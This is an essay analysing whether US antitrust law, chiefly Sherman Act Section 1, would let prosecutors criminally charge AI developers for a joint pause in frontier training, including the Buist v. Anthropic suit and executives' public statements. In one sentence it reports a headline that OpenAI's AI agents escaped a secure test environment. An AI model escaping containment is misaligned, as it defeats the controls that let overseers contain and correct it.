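# Would the US Justice Department Criminally Prosecute AI Developers for a Joint Safety Pause?

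## What the crime is and which kinds of pause are in question

US antitrust law forbids certain agreements between competing companies and treats the worst of them as crimes. The main statute is the *Sherman Act* of 1890. Prosecutors mostly use it against people who fix prices or rig bids, some of whom go to prison. In 2026 a less familiar kind of agreement came under discussion, in which the leading AI developers would stop or slow their work together. A handful of companies, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable AI models, and some of these companies' leaders think the work is moving too fast to be safe. A joint pause would in form be an agreement among rivals to make less of what they sell, which can be a felony.

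In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued for slowing down in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. Stan (2026) reports in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that Amodei wrote that coordinating on pace would need an antitrust waiver, and that Sam Altman said OpenAI would not wait for one. Four consumers then sued four developers over an alleged agreement, according to Stan. Their suit is civil, and only the government can bring a criminal case.

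### Section 1

The relevant law is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which outlaws every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade" among American states or with other countries. Read literally, it would outlaw much of ordinary business, because nearly every contract restrains somebody's trade. A bakery that promises its whole Saturday output to one café, for example, can no longer sell it to another. Courts gave up the literal reading more than a century ago. In *Ohio et al. v. American Express Co. et al* (2018), the U.S. Supreme Court cited a 1911 decision that took "restraint of trade" to mean undue restraint, and repeated that Section 1 outlaws only unreasonable restraints. Most disputes over Section 1 are therefore about whether a restraint is unreasonable.

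The second sentence of Section 1 makes the same conduct a felony. Congress did not define the crime separately, so the same language supports a civil suit or an indictment, and the government chooses which to bring. "Person" in the Act includes corporations, so prosecutors can charge both a company and its executives.

A company faces a fine of up to $100 million. An individual faces up to $1 million, up to ten years in prison, or both. The fine can go higher: as the U.S. Department of Justice's *Antitrust Statutes* explains, the ceiling is the greatest of the fixed sum, twice what the crime gained and twice what it cost the victims. A cartel that overcharged its customers by $300 million could therefore pay $600 million. A safety pause would make for awkward arithmetic, since developers that stop training may gain nothing from it and may well lose money. A prosecutor who wanted more than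 $100 million would probably have to prove what customers lost by waiting for a model that nobody had built. (These are maximums; the sentence a judge would actually impose is a separate calculation.)

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Federal Antitrust Crime* (2023), a primer for investigators, lists three things the government must prove for the offences it charges most often: that the conspiracy existed at about the time alleged, that the defendant knowingly joined it, and that it had some connection to interstate or foreign commerce. Companies that sell AI services across the country would have little room to dispute the third. The agreement itself is the crime, so prosecutors need not show that the conspirators carried it out, that it succeeded, or that anybody lost money. Taken at face value, that means developers could commit the offence by signing a pause agreement, even if the danger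 meant to trigger the pause never appeared.

The government has five years to bring charges. That is longer than a presidential term, so the officials in office when developers make an agreement may not be the ones who decide whether to prosecute it.

### Civil suit or felony charge

The Antitrust Division of the Justice Department (the Division) enforces the Sherman Act both criminally and civilly. The other federal competition agency, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), can challenge the same conduct under its own statute but cannot prosecute anyone. Private parties harmed by a violation can sue for three times their losses.

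When the Division sues civilly, it asks a judge to stop the violation. The Sherman Act lets the court issue a temporary order while the case is pending and a permanent one at the end. Nobody goes to prison, and the Division needs only to show that its account is more likely true than not. For example, the United States and seventeen states sued Google over digital advertising technology under Sections 1 and 2 of the Act (Section 2 covers monopolization), according to the U.S. Department of Justice's page for the Division. A civil order against a pause would presumably forbid the agreement but leave each developer free to decide for itself whether to stop or continue.

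According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Criminal Enforcement*, the Division can open a criminal case as a preliminary inquiry or go directly to a grand jury, a panel of sixteen to twenty-three citizens that meets in secret and can compel documents and testimony. The defence has no right to present its side to the grand jury. If at least twelve grand jurors find probable cause, they return an indictment, the formal charge. The standard is much higher at trial, where the prosecution must prove every element beyond reasonable doubt and all twelve jurors must agree to convict.

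The government cannot appeal an acquittal, because the Constitution bars trying a person twice for the same offence. A convicted defendant can appeal, and the government usually can too if a judge dismisses the indictment before trial. But once a jury has acquitted, the Division cannot ask a higher court whether the judge gave that jury the wrong instructions. This is a real disadvantage when the legal theory is untested, since the Division could appeal if it lost a civil case on the same theory.

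The primer's main example of criminal enforcement is the air transportation investigation. The Division charged 22 airlines and 21 executives with fixing passenger fares and cargo rates, and recovered more than $1.8 billion in fines. Customers who later bring civil suits can use a successful prosecution as prima facie evidence, which suffices unless the defendant rebuts it.

### Two ways to be unreasonable

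Courts sort restraints into two groups, and a defendant's prospects depend heavily on which group the agreement falls into.

Some agreements are illegal per se. Courts condemn them without examining the particular agreement's effects or the reasons for it, because agreements of that type "always or almost always tend to restrict competition and decrease output", a phrase the U.S. Supreme Court quoted in the American Express case. Typically only agreements between competitors qualify, and the standard cases are fixing prices, rigging bids and dividing up markets. Suppose the only two bakeries in a town agree to charge at least six dollars a loaf. It is no defence that flour has gone up, that one of them is close to bankruptcy, or that the town would be worse off with a single bakery. The prosecutor must prove that the bakeries made the agreement, but not that the price of bread went up.

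Everything else falls under the rule of reason, the ordinary test, in which a court weighs an agreement's harms to competition against its benefits to competition. The FTC gives partnership as an example. Two plumbers who used to bid against each other and now form one firm have restrained trade in the sense that they no longer compete, but they may take on bigger jobs and answer calls at night, and the arrangement may be lawful. Courts usually proceed in three steps. The plaintiff must first show that the restraint substantially harms competition, to the detriment of consumers, in a defined market. The defendant must then offer a justification in terms of competition. If the defendant does, the plaintiff can still win by showing that the parties could reasonably have had the same benefit by less restrictive means.

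That can be slow and expensive to litigate. The American Express case concerned a contract term that barred shops from steering customers toward cheaper cards. The United States and several states sued in 2010, won after a seven-week trial, lost on appeal, and lost again in the Supreme Court in 2018, at the first of the three steps. It is hard to imagine asking a jury to settle such a dispute beyond reasonable doubt, and the Division generally does not try. The U.S. Department of Justice says it generally reserves criminal charges under Section 1 for per se illegal agreements among competitors. How courts would classify a halt in AI training is contested, and the risk of prosecution depends largely on the answer.

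### Five kinds of pause

"Pause" covers several arrangements with quite different legal exposure. All of them concern frontier training, which means training AI models that match or exceed the most capable so far. Most of the designs come from two sources. One is Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, a 2026 essay from the company's Anthropic Institute on recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system would design and build its own successor without human help. The other is a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, which *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead 2026) calls the most developed pause proposal.

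In Alaga and Schuett's scheme, as Felstead describes it, developers or outside evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities, such as those that might help someone build a biological weapon. When a model fails, its developer stops work on it, and the other developers are notified and stop work on similar models. Somebody then investigates the capability and finds a way to contain it. Work resumes once the models meet safety thresholds that the developers set in advance. The scheme's several versions differ in how firmly each developer commits itself.

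Advocates want the pause to be joint because a developer that stops alone mostly changes which company leads, and if the least cautious company takes over, everyone may end up less safe. Each developer may also believe it is more careful than its rivals, which gives it a reason to continue unless it is confident that the others have stopped.

A *unilateral pause* is a halt that one developer decides on by itself, whatever others do. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026), Anthropic's chief executive announced that the company had delayed pretraining its next model (the first and largest stage of training) by at least six weeks, from November to January, mainly to improve security and alignment, which is how reliably the model does what its makers intend. Amodei called the delay very substantial in a race where American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. In the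 voluntary version of Alaga and Schuett's scheme, each developer also decides for itself, though under public pressure. Felstead thinks this version raises little antitrust concern, since Section 1 requires an agreement, which a company cannot make alone.

A developer makes a *conditional pledge* when it says publicly that it will pause if its rivals verifiably do so too. The Anthropic Institute came close to making one in an essay. It wrote that if systems existed to verify that others had really stopped, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause", provided that other developers at or near the frontier did the same. This is a forecast with two conditions, well short of a promise, but it still publicly tells competitors what a market leader would do if they paused. OpenAI's charter contains an older and more unusual commitment, to "stop competing with and start assisting" a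 safety-conscious project that comes close to artificial general intelligence before OpenAI does. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, points out that a company can stop competing on its own, but the assistance would presumably need the other side's consent, and the charter mentions working out the details in "case-by-case agreements".

In the full version, a *mutual pause agreement*, rival developers expressly commit to stop under shared conditions, and each can check on the others. Anthropic thinks a meaningful pause would need something like this, with several well-resourced developers in more than one country agreeing to the same terms. The terms would have to settle what triggers the pause, what ends it and who decides disputes. Verification is the hard part technically, because a training run is much easier to hide than a missile silo. A developer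 that secretly carried on while the others waited could take the lead. The legal problem is the agreement itself. Felstead argues that commitment, notice, verification and penalties for cheating would make such a pause work, but would also prove to a court that the rivals had agreed.

Alaga and Schuett also describe a version in which no developer signs anything with a competitor. In an *auditor-run pause*, each developer contracts separately with the same auditor, which runs the tests and triggers the pauses. If developer A's new model fails, the auditor tells A to stop and also tells B and C to stop work on similar models, as their own contracts provide. Felstead considers this more defensible than a direct agreement but is not fully reassured, because one company's failed test still reduces another company's output. Much would depend on what B and C knew about each other's contracts when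 they signed.

The last kind is a *government-convened pause*, in which officials ask for a pause, host the talks or approve the result, but no statute requires it. The AI Daily Brief's *The AI Industry Asks Government to Slow It Down* (2026) describes a July statement in which more than 1,100 employees of frontier developers, including Amodei, asked the US government to support an international effort to pace AI development. If Congress ordered developers to stop at specified capability thresholds, most of the antitrust problem would disappear, as Felstead notes, because companies that obey a binding law are not conspiring. An official's encouragement would give developers much weaker protection.

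A prosecutor looking at any of these pauses would first ask whether the developers agreed at all, since without an agreement there is no Section 1 case. The next question is whether a court would treat the agreement as per se illegal or apply the rule of reason. If it is per se illegal, the prosecutor would have to consider what the executives must have known or meant, whether a sincere belief that they were preventing a disaster matters, and whether the law gave them fair warning that a safety pause could be a crime. The prosecutor would also have to ask what officials said and did beforehand, because defendants who thought they had the government's approval would certainly raise it. Even if the case survived all these questions, the Division might not bring it, since prosecutors routinely decline cases they could bring. That decision would depend on the Division's charging policy, its treatment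 of earlier agreements that companies defended as good for the public, its record with juries when it tried to extend the criminal law to new kinds of agreement, and what the officials now in charge want.

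## Proving that rival developers agreed

Two executives who each commit to the same plan have made an agreement under Section 1, even if they never signed anything or spoke, and whether or not a court would enforce it as a contract. Prosecutors can prove the agreement from the surrounding circumstances, since cartel members rarely record what they agreed. But a company that watches its rivals and then decides for itself has not made an agreement, even if it does exactly what they do. If one of a town's two bakeries raises its price and the other sees the new price in the window and matches it, neither has violated Section 1, even though customers pay more.

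If AI developers signed a mutual pause agreement, there would be little dispute that they had agreed. Agreement would be harder to prove if executives made public statements about slowing down, read each other's statements, and then slowed down. Something like the first half of that sequence happened in September 2026.

### Parallel conduct and accepted invitations

In *Theatre Enterprises v. Paramount* (1954), the owner of a new cinema in a Baltimore shopping district wanted to show films on their first release. Every major distributor refused and kept first runs for the downtown cinemas. A jury found no conspiracy, and the Supreme Court upheld the verdict. The Court said that a jury may treat parallel behaviour as evidence of agreement, but that the behaviour is not itself an agreement. Each distributor had its own reason to refuse, because a downtown cinema drew on a much larger audience.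 By the same logic, three developers that delayed training after the same alarming incident would have a good defence if the matching delays were the only evidence.

The government did better in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939). The manager of a Texas cinema chain wrote to eight film distributors, asking them to require cheaper cinemas to charge at least 25 cents for later showings of major films and to stop showing those films in double bills. Each letter named all eight addressees, so each distributor knew that its competitors had received the same request. Most of them largely complied. The government had no direct proof that the distributors had discussed the request with one another, but the Court held that it was enough that they knew they were being invited to act together and joined in.

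Developers in an auditor-run pause would look quite like the eight distributors if each contracted separately with the same auditor, knowing that its rivals had the same terms and that the plan would work only if they all signed.

Courts usually define agreement as a conscious commitment to a common scheme. That definition comes from *Monsanto v. Spray-Rite* (1984), which also set a test for ambiguous evidence. Monsanto had dropped a herbicide dealer after other dealers complained about its low prices. The Court held that complaints followed by a termination were not enough to prove an agreement, because a manufacturer might drop a discounter for its own reasons. The dealer also needed evidence tending to exclude the possibility that Monsanto had acted independently. It had such evidence and kept its verdict. Two years later, in *Matsushita*, the Court applied the test to an alleged conspiracy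 among competitors.

Lawyers look for "plus factors", facts that make independent action a less believable explanation. One of the most important is conduct that would hurt a company if it acted alone but make sense if its rivals did the same. A pause may well fit that description, and its advocates have said so publicly.

### What changes in a criminal case

All of those cases were civil, as was *Bell Atlantic v. Twombly* (2007), which governs how much a plaintiff must allege before a case can proceed. Telephone customers claimed that the regional phone companies had agreed to stay out of each other's territories, but their complaint showed only that each company had stayed out and asserted that a conspiracy was the reason. The Supreme Court held that the complaint should be dismissed because it needed enough facts to make an agreement plausible, and each company had obvious reasons of its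 own not to compete there.

The customers had also quoted one chief executive, who told a newspaper that competing in a neighbour's territory might earn a quick dollar but would not be right. The Court said that judges could read the whole article, in which the executive also gave a business reason for staying out. When plaintiffs use public quotations to allege a conspiracy, defendants are likely to give the judge the full text.

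*Twombly* does not apply to indictments. An indictment needs to state the elements of the offence and give the defendant fair notice of the charge, and a grand jury will already have found probable cause. With weak evidence of an agreement, the Division might therefore start a prosecution more easily than a private plaintiff could start a lawsuit. But the prosecution would be harder to win, because a criminal jury that thinks it 60% likely that the rivals agreed must acquit, even though a civil jury should find for the plaintiff on that point.

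Agreement has the same definition in civil and criminal cases. Prosecutors can use *Interstate Circuit*, but not all of its reasoning. The Court drew an inference against the distributors because they had not called the executives who knew what had happened, whereas a prosecutor cannot ask a jury to hold an executive's silence against that executive.

### An invitation that nobody accepts

Section 1 has no attempt offence, so an executive who proposes a cartel commits no Section 1 crime unless the rival agrees. The Justice Department ran into this problem in 1982, when Robert Crandall, the president of American Airlines, called Howard Putnam, the president of Braniff. "Raise your goddamn fares twenty percent," Crandall said. "I'll raise mine the next morning." Putnam had recorded the call and gave the tape to the government.

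The Department instead sued under Section 2, alleging that Crandall had attempted to monopolize. A trial judge dismissed the suit, but the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, revived it in *United States v. American Airlines* (1984). The two airlines together carried more than 90% of non-stop passengers between Dallas–Fort Worth and eight major cities. The appeals court reasoned that if Putnam had agreed, the airlines would immediately have had monopoly power, so the proposal itself came dangerously close to success. The judges added that they were not creating an attempt offence under Section 1.

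This was a civil suit, and it ended in a settlement. But violating Section 2 is also a felony, and in 2022 the Division obtained a guilty plea on a similar theory from Nathan Zito, the president of a Montana paving company. Zito had proposed to a competitor that they divide up several states. So an unaccepted invitation can lead to a conviction, at least when the defendant pleads guilty.

It seems like a stretch for the Division to charge a developer for publicly inviting its rivals to slow down. Prosecutors would have to prove a specific intent to gain monopoly power and a dangerous probability of getting it. Crandall needed one man to agree and wanted higher fares, whereas a developer that called for an industry-wide slowdown would need several companies to accept and would presumably say that it wanted time for safety work.

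The FTC can challenge an invitation to collude under its own statute without proving either an agreement or a near-monopoly. In 2006 it settled a case against Valassis, a publisher of newspaper coupon inserts, whose chief executive had used a call with investors to describe how the company would end a price war if its rival cooperated. A conditional pledge to pause resembles such an invitation, but the FTC's remedy is a civil order.

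### What the developers said, in order

The exchange began with the employees' request for government help, which SiliconANGLE's *AI researchers call for new tools that can slow automated model development* (2026) dates to 28 July. Their open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026), said that each company was under "intense competitive pressure not to unilaterally slow". Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace the Frontier* noted that OpenAI and Anthropic had endorsed the letter as companies.

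None of this committed anybody to train more slowly. A prosecutor might still want the jury to see it, because the signatories themselves said that companies that would not slow down alone might do so together, which is the plus factor. One of them, John Schulman of the AI company Thinking Machines, went further in a comment published with *Pacing the Frontier*. He said he would like developers to start designing coordination mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved.

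Amodei's essay followed on Saturday 12 September and set out a three-step plan. First, each company would give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's, which Anthropic committed to do on its own. Second, companies in democratic countries would coordinate on safety standards and on limits to the rate of "unchecked AI progress". The third step concerned coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training", and that some useful forms of coordination were "legally challenging" and would need government support. Fortune's *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026) quotes him as saying that the government would not have to take part but would have to "issue a narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations".

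The replies came the same day. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Altman as writing, "I agree with Dario that we need to pace the frontier." He called the evaluators a great idea, said OpenAI would do the same, and said pacing had been a primary topic inside the company in recent weeks. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, posted "Dario is right". Demis Hassabis, the co-founder of Google DeepMind, also responded in agreement, Fortune reports.

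Altman's remark about not waiting for a waiver came later, and press accounts blur this. Fortune puts the replies on 12 September and then quotes the remark as a response to Amodei, with no separate date, so a reader could easily take the two statements for one. Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman*, places the remark in a post early on Monday 14 September. The post's identification number, which encodes the time, gives just after 4 a.m. Universal Time that day, when it was still Sunday evening in California. (Constantin's earlier article has a slip of its own. It describes the essay both as a day old and as published on Saturday, and the article itself appeared on that Saturday.)

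In the later post, Altman welcomed a federal framework of consistent safety requirements and wrote that OpenAI could "begin the work of providing this confidence" without new legislation or a waiver. According to Constantin, the work Altman went on to describe was largely internal: OpenAI now writes a safety case, an explicit argument that a step is safe enough to take, before any training run that it expects to raise capability significantly. He may have meant that OpenAI could improve its own practices without anyone's permission. A less friendly reading is that the companies would coordinate first and deal with the legal questions afterwards.

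Abdullahi (2026), in *OpenAI Says AI Safety Coordination Could Collide With Antitrust Law*, reported on 14 September that OpenAI had approached members of Congress to find out whether a coordinated slowdown would violate antitrust law.

The most useful statement for a prosecutor may be one from Chris Lehane, OpenAI's policy chief. The day after Altman's second post, Lehane confirmed that the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks, according to Stan. That would put the start of the work before Amodei's essay. If there was an agreement, it may have been made in those conversations and then publicized in the September posts. But Lehane's confirmation does not establish whether the companies promised to train fewer models or only worked together on how to test them.

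### Buist v. Anthropic

Four subscribers to the companies' chatbots filed *Buist v. Anthropic PBC* in the federal court for the Northern District of California on 18 September, six days after the essay. They sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of paying subscribers, and want treble damages, an injunction and a jury trial. They allege that the four companies agreed to improve competing products more slowly, and that this makes a subscription worth less.

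The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and the replies as acceptance, much as in a contract. In their words, the agreement was "proposed in public, accepted in public, and confirmed in public". As Stan describes it, the complaint takes its facts only from named executives' public statements and press reports, with no internal documents, confidential witnesses or minutes of meetings. The plaintiffs do not claim that the safety concerns are fake. They cite the waiver request as proof that the companies knew the risk, though that is more relevant to intent than to whether anyone agreed.

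By early December 2026, no court appeared to have ruled on whether the complaint was sufficient. Defendants in such cases normally begin by moving to dismiss. These plaintiffs can point to a proposal, which the telephone customers in *Twombly* could not, but they will have trouble showing that Amodei's rivals accepted what he proposed. Altman specifically promised to match Amodei's first step, the use of outside evaluators, which does not by itself slow anything down. The alleged restraint is in the second step. On that, Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" but gave no amount, date or threshold, and Musk's response was only three words long.

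An older case over airline bag fees suggests how *Buist* might go. In October 2008 the chief executive of AirTran told investment analysts that the airline was prepared to charge for a first checked bag but would rather not go before Delta, its main competitor in Atlanta. Delta announced a fee about two weeks later, and AirTran soon followed. Passengers sued. The judge let the claim past the pleading stage but later ruled for the airlines without a trial, and the Eleventh Circuit affirmed in 2018. Delta's internal records showed that it had its own reasons for the fee. One difference is that the AirTran plaintiffs could point to two bag fees, while the *Buist* plaintiffs filed within a week of the essay, before developers had slowed down much.

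### What prosecutors could take from it

Prosecutors could use the public statements in a criminal case fairly easily. A defendant's own words are admissible against that defendant, and nobody disputes that Amodei published the essay. Using one executive's statement against another company is harder because the statement is usually hearsay, meaning an out-of-court statement offered to prove that what it asserts is true. Prosecutors could argue that an offer and an acceptance are acts rather than assertions, or that the speakers were already conspirators, but a judge would have to accept one of those arguments. Prosecutors mostly could not use the press reports. For Lehane's confirmation, the Division would want a recording, a witness who heard it, or the messages between the companies.

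The Justice Department could probably get the developers' messages to each other. A grand jury can demand the companies' files at the outset, while the *Buist* plaintiffs must survive a motion to dismiss before they can count on full access to them. This is the largest difference between a criminal prosecution and a private civil suit, and it could help either side. A message in which one developer promises another to hold back a training run until spring would be stronger evidence of an agreement than all the posts combined. Several weeks of messages about evaluation methods would be close to a complete defence.

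On the public record alone, a conviction seems very unlikely. An indictment would have to describe the agreement, and it is hard to say what term the four companies would have broken by carrying on as before. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026), published on 16 September, described acting on the shared sentiment as the harder part. Later reports weaken the case further. *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026) shows that by 5 October Altman was pushing back against Anthropic's call for slower development. *Sam Altman Says He Doesn't Know if Anthropic's AI Development Is Safe* (Katz, 2026) reported on 18 November that he was also questioning Anthropic's approach to safety. Conspirators do quarrel, and cheating does not undo an existing agreement. But a jury would have to find beyond reasonable doubt that these men had committed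 to a common plan, when two of them were publicly disagreeing about it within a month.

### Anthropic's own delay

Anthropic's training delay is the clearest example so far of a developer slowing down with no sign of an agreement. Amodei announced it in his second essay, which *Dario Amodei outlines AI policy suggestions, Anthropic’s internal safety efforts* (Deutscher, 2026) covered on 30 November. He described the company's steps as "voluntary and unilateral" and proposed legislation to bind everybody. The delay did not depend on what OpenAI or Google did, and Anthropic gave security and alignment as its own reasons for it. Amodei's description doesn't prove that the delay was unilateral, but a prosecutor would need evidence that it wasn't, such as a message from a rival promising to wait as well.

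The delay also weakens the plus factor, because it is harder to argue that no developer would slow down without a deal when one apparently has. In another example, OpenAI paused training for a second time after its AI agents escaped a secure test environment, according to a Fortune headline from 26 September. An escape like that gives a developer reason to stop regardless of what its competitors do.

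*On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, by the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), has a section headed "OpenAI Also Wants to Pace". If a rival now matched Anthropic's delay, that would at first be ordinary parallel conduct. Amodei offers an innocent explanation for such imitation, which he calls the "Race to the Top". When a recruit chooses Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks the recruit to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies often take an interest in the practice soon afterwards. They would then be copying Anthropic to compete for staff, and antitrust law is supposed to protect roughly that kind of competition.

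But Amodei has also publicly asked his competitors to slow down with him, and the *Interstate Circuit* distributors were found to have conspired because they knowingly went along with such a request. A developer that followed Anthropic would be wise to have records from the time showing why it would have delayed anyway, as Delta did.

### Openness and verification

Secrecy usually helps the prosecution because jurors tend to conclude from it that the participants knew they were doing wrong. In the 1990s, for example, the makers of lysine, an animal feed additive, used a trade association as cover for price-fixing meetings, some of which the FBI filmed. Prosecutors would lack this kind of evidence against developers that published a pause agreement and sent a copy to the Justice Department.

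Developers that signed and published a pause would also give up the defence that there was no agreement. Openness has never been a defence to that element. In *Goldfarb v. Virginia State Bar* (1975), a civil case, the Supreme Court found a price-fixing violation even though a county bar association had openly published its schedule of minimum legal fees. Prosecutors could use the signed document to prove the agreement, and the trial would be about whether it was illegal and what the signatories intended.

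Verifying a pause would make the agreement behind it easier to prove. Price-fixing cartels use the same kinds of inspections, notices and penalties to enforce their agreements. Prosecutors value these measures as evidence because companies do not normally monitor a competitor's compliance unless they have an agreement with it.

Amodei called embedded evaluators the key step for making pacing commitments verifiable. Anthropic's version of the step appears lawful enough, because one company lets outsiders in and they can publish what they find. The legal position would change if the evaluators told the other developers whether each had stopped, under contracts that released every developer once one resumed. Those terms would make the pause far more credible, but prosecutors could use each of them as evidence of an agreement. A developer that wanted verification without an agreement would have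 to let evaluators in, ask for nothing in return, and accept that its rivals might read the evaluators' report and keep training.

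## Whether a joint halt is illegal whatever its reasons

The Division generally prosecutes only per se illegal agreements, and the argument that a joint pause is one of them is short:

1. Agreements among competitors to limit output are illegal per se.
2. A joint halt in frontier training limits output.
3. Courts do not consider justifications for per se illegal agreements, so the developers' safety reasons are irrelevant.

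Felstead thinks this argument could well succeed against a signed pause agreement and that a developer's lawyers may have good reason to advise against signing one. But the argument's third step depends on the first two, and both have gaps.

### Agreements to produce less

The usual authority for the first step is *NCAA v. Board of Regents* (1984). The National Collegiate Athletic Association (NCAA), which governs American college sport, limited how many football games its members could show on television and in effect set the price of the broadcasts. Two universities sued, and the Supreme Court wrote that courts ordinarily condemn both price-fixing and output limits as per se illegal. The two usually have the same effect. If a town's only two bakeries agree to bake half as many loaves, the price of bread will rise even without an agreement on price.

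But the Court applied the rule of reason to the NCAA instead of the per se rule, because college football could not exist unless colleges agreed on some things, such as the size of the field and the number of players. The Court still ruled against the NCAA.

Developers would struggle to use this exception because they have released frontier models for years without a joint halt, so the product doesn't depend on one. A defence lawyer might argue that the real product is *safe* frontier AI, which no developer can supply while racing the others. I expect a judge would answer that each developer is free to slow down on its own and advertise that it has done so.

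*Broadcast Music v. CBS* (1979) is somewhat more useful to them. Thousands of composers had licensed their songs through two organizations, each of which sold broadcasters the right to play its whole catalogue for a single fee. CBS called this price-fixing, and in a literal sense it was. The Court still declined to apply the per se rule, because no composer could have offered such a licence alone and negotiating song by song would have been prohibitively expensive. A training halt creates no comparable new product. But the Court also said that judges should apply the per se rule to a type of restraint only after considerable experience with it. In *Leegin* (2007) it added that they must be able to predict with confidence that the restraint would fail the rule of reason in all or almost all cases. It is hard to see how a judge could have that confidence about the first AI pause to reach a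 court.

*Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead 2025) cites the NCAA case for a similar principle, that courts may decline to apply the per se rule when they lack experience with an arrangement. This seems to misread the case, because the Court mentioned lack of experience only to say that its decision did not rest on it. A defendant would do better to cite *Broadcast Music*.

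Prosecutors would answer with *Arizona v. Maricopa County Medical Society* (1982). Doctors had agreed on maximum fees and argued that the courts knew too little about health care to condemn the agreement automatically. The Court rejected that argument, saying the per se rule does not need to be justified again for each industry. AI is also a new industry, but an agreement among competitors to produce less is a centuries-old kind of restraint.

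Much depends on whether the pause is an old restraint in a new industry or a new kind of restraint. If four developers promise that none of them will release a new model before June, the restraint looks old. If they promise to stop work on any model that fails a test for helping to build biological weapons, and to resume once somebody has fixed the problem, the agreement is closer to a product standard. The Supreme Court observed in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) that a standard is itself an implicit agreement not to make certain products, but courts usually judge standards under the rule of reason.

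The same case shows why judges would be suspicious. Makers of steel conduit, the pipe that protects electrical wiring, packed a standards meeting with recruits to vote down a competing plastic product. Opponents of the plastic argued that it was a fire hazard.

### Whether training is output

Developers sell access to finished models. If they stopped training new ones, customers could keep using the current models, and sales might rise for a while because developers could use some of the chips freed from training to serve customers. On this view, a pause restricts an input to future products without reducing current output.

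Felstead defines an output restriction broadly enough to include limits on development, which settles by definition whether a joint halt counts as one. The Supreme Court's main examples, however, involved things people could already buy, such as football broadcasts. Prosecutors could reasonably reply that if carmakers agreed not to build any new factories, keeping the old ones running would not excuse the agreement. That argument is stronger for frontier models, which go out of date much faster than factories.

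Courts applied different legal tests to agreements about inputs in two food cases. In the early 1960s a poor harvest left the United States short of durum, the hard wheat used for pasta. Macaroni makers agreed to use a blend with only half durum, which kept them from bidding up its price. In *National Macaroni Manufacturers Association v. FTC* (1965), a federal appeals court agreed with the FTC that this was per se illegal. In the later case, egg producers adopted animal-welfare rules that gave each hen more space, and buyers sued because fewer hens lay fewer eggs. The Third Circuit held in 2020 that the rule of reason applied, since the programme was not an express agreement to reduce the supply of eggs. The producers won that case, though a jury in Chicago found against several defendants over related conduct in 2023.

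The developers' case looks stronger if the pause resembles the egg rules, which told producers how to keep hens. Lower output was a consequence of those rules, though buyers said it was the purpose. An agreement not to train models above a certain size affects what gets made much more directly than an agreement not to continue with a model that fails a certain test. I doubt that a judge would ignore the difference, although a test that every new model was bound to fail would amount to a halt.

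The details of Alaga and Schuett's scheme make it harder to defend. As Felstead describes it, developers that learn of a rival's failed test also stop *deploying* similar models and hold back related research. Stopping deployment clearly limits sales. A pause confined to training would be easier to defend, but it could leave a dangerous capability in use.

The plaintiffs in *Buist* mostly avoid the question of quantity. Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*, reports that they do not object to a company slowing down alone. Their theory concerns the quality of future products, and it may well describe a real harm to competition. The Mercatus Center, a research institute at George Mason University, lists suppression of innovation as a harm alongside output restriction in its comments to the antitrust agencies. But an agreement to improve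 products more slowly is not one of the standard per se categories.

American courts have said little about agreements to limit research. The Division once sued carmakers for jointly holding back smog controls, but the case settled without a ruling on whether the agreement was per se illegal. The closest decisions may be those about delayed drugs. The maker of Cardizem, a heart medicine, agreed to pay a generic manufacturer $10 million a quarter to keep its version off the market, and in 2003 the Sixth Circuit held that the agreement was per se illegal. Ten years later, in *FTC v. Actavis*, the Supreme Court applied the rule of reason to similar payments that settled patent disputes. Both cases involved a competitor whose product was ready or nearly ready to sell, while an AI model that nobody has trained is much more speculative.

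### When good reasons count

Whether a pause is per se illegal is a separate question from whether safety can justify it, though many discussions of a safety pause conflate the two. A pause could fall outside the per se rule and still be unlawful because safety does not count as a justification. In that case the developers might lose a civil suit, but under its usual policy the Division would not indict them.

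The leading case on justification is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The engineers' code of ethics barred them from discussing fees until a client had chosen an engineer. They argued that price competition would lead to shoddy designs that endangered the public. The Supreme Court called this "nothing less than a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Congress had already decided that competition was good for quality as well as price, and the Court said that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the statute.

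Felstead suggests that courts might be more lenient about frontier AI, because the possible harm is catastrophic and would fall largely on people who had no part in any transaction. The second point does not distinguish AI from engineering very well, since a bridge collapse also kills people who never hired an engineer. The scale of the danger is a better distinction, but the Court reasoned that Congress decides when competition is too dangerous.

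*Professional Engineers* therefore makes it harder to win a civil case by proving that AI is dangerous. It has much less bearing on whether a pause is a crime, because the Court was explaining which justifications count under the rule of reason, and a criminal defendant whose conduct is judged under that rule has usually already won.

The more threatening precedent for criminal purposes is *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990). About a hundred lawyers in Washington, D.C., represented poor defendants for $30 an hour in court and $20 outside it. In 1983 they stopped taking new cases until the city raised their pay, which it did within about two weeks. The Supreme Court was willing to assume that the old rates were too low and that defendants would get better lawyers at the new ones, but it still held that the boycott was per se illegal. The Court compared the per se rule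 to a speed limit, which applies to skilled drivers too.

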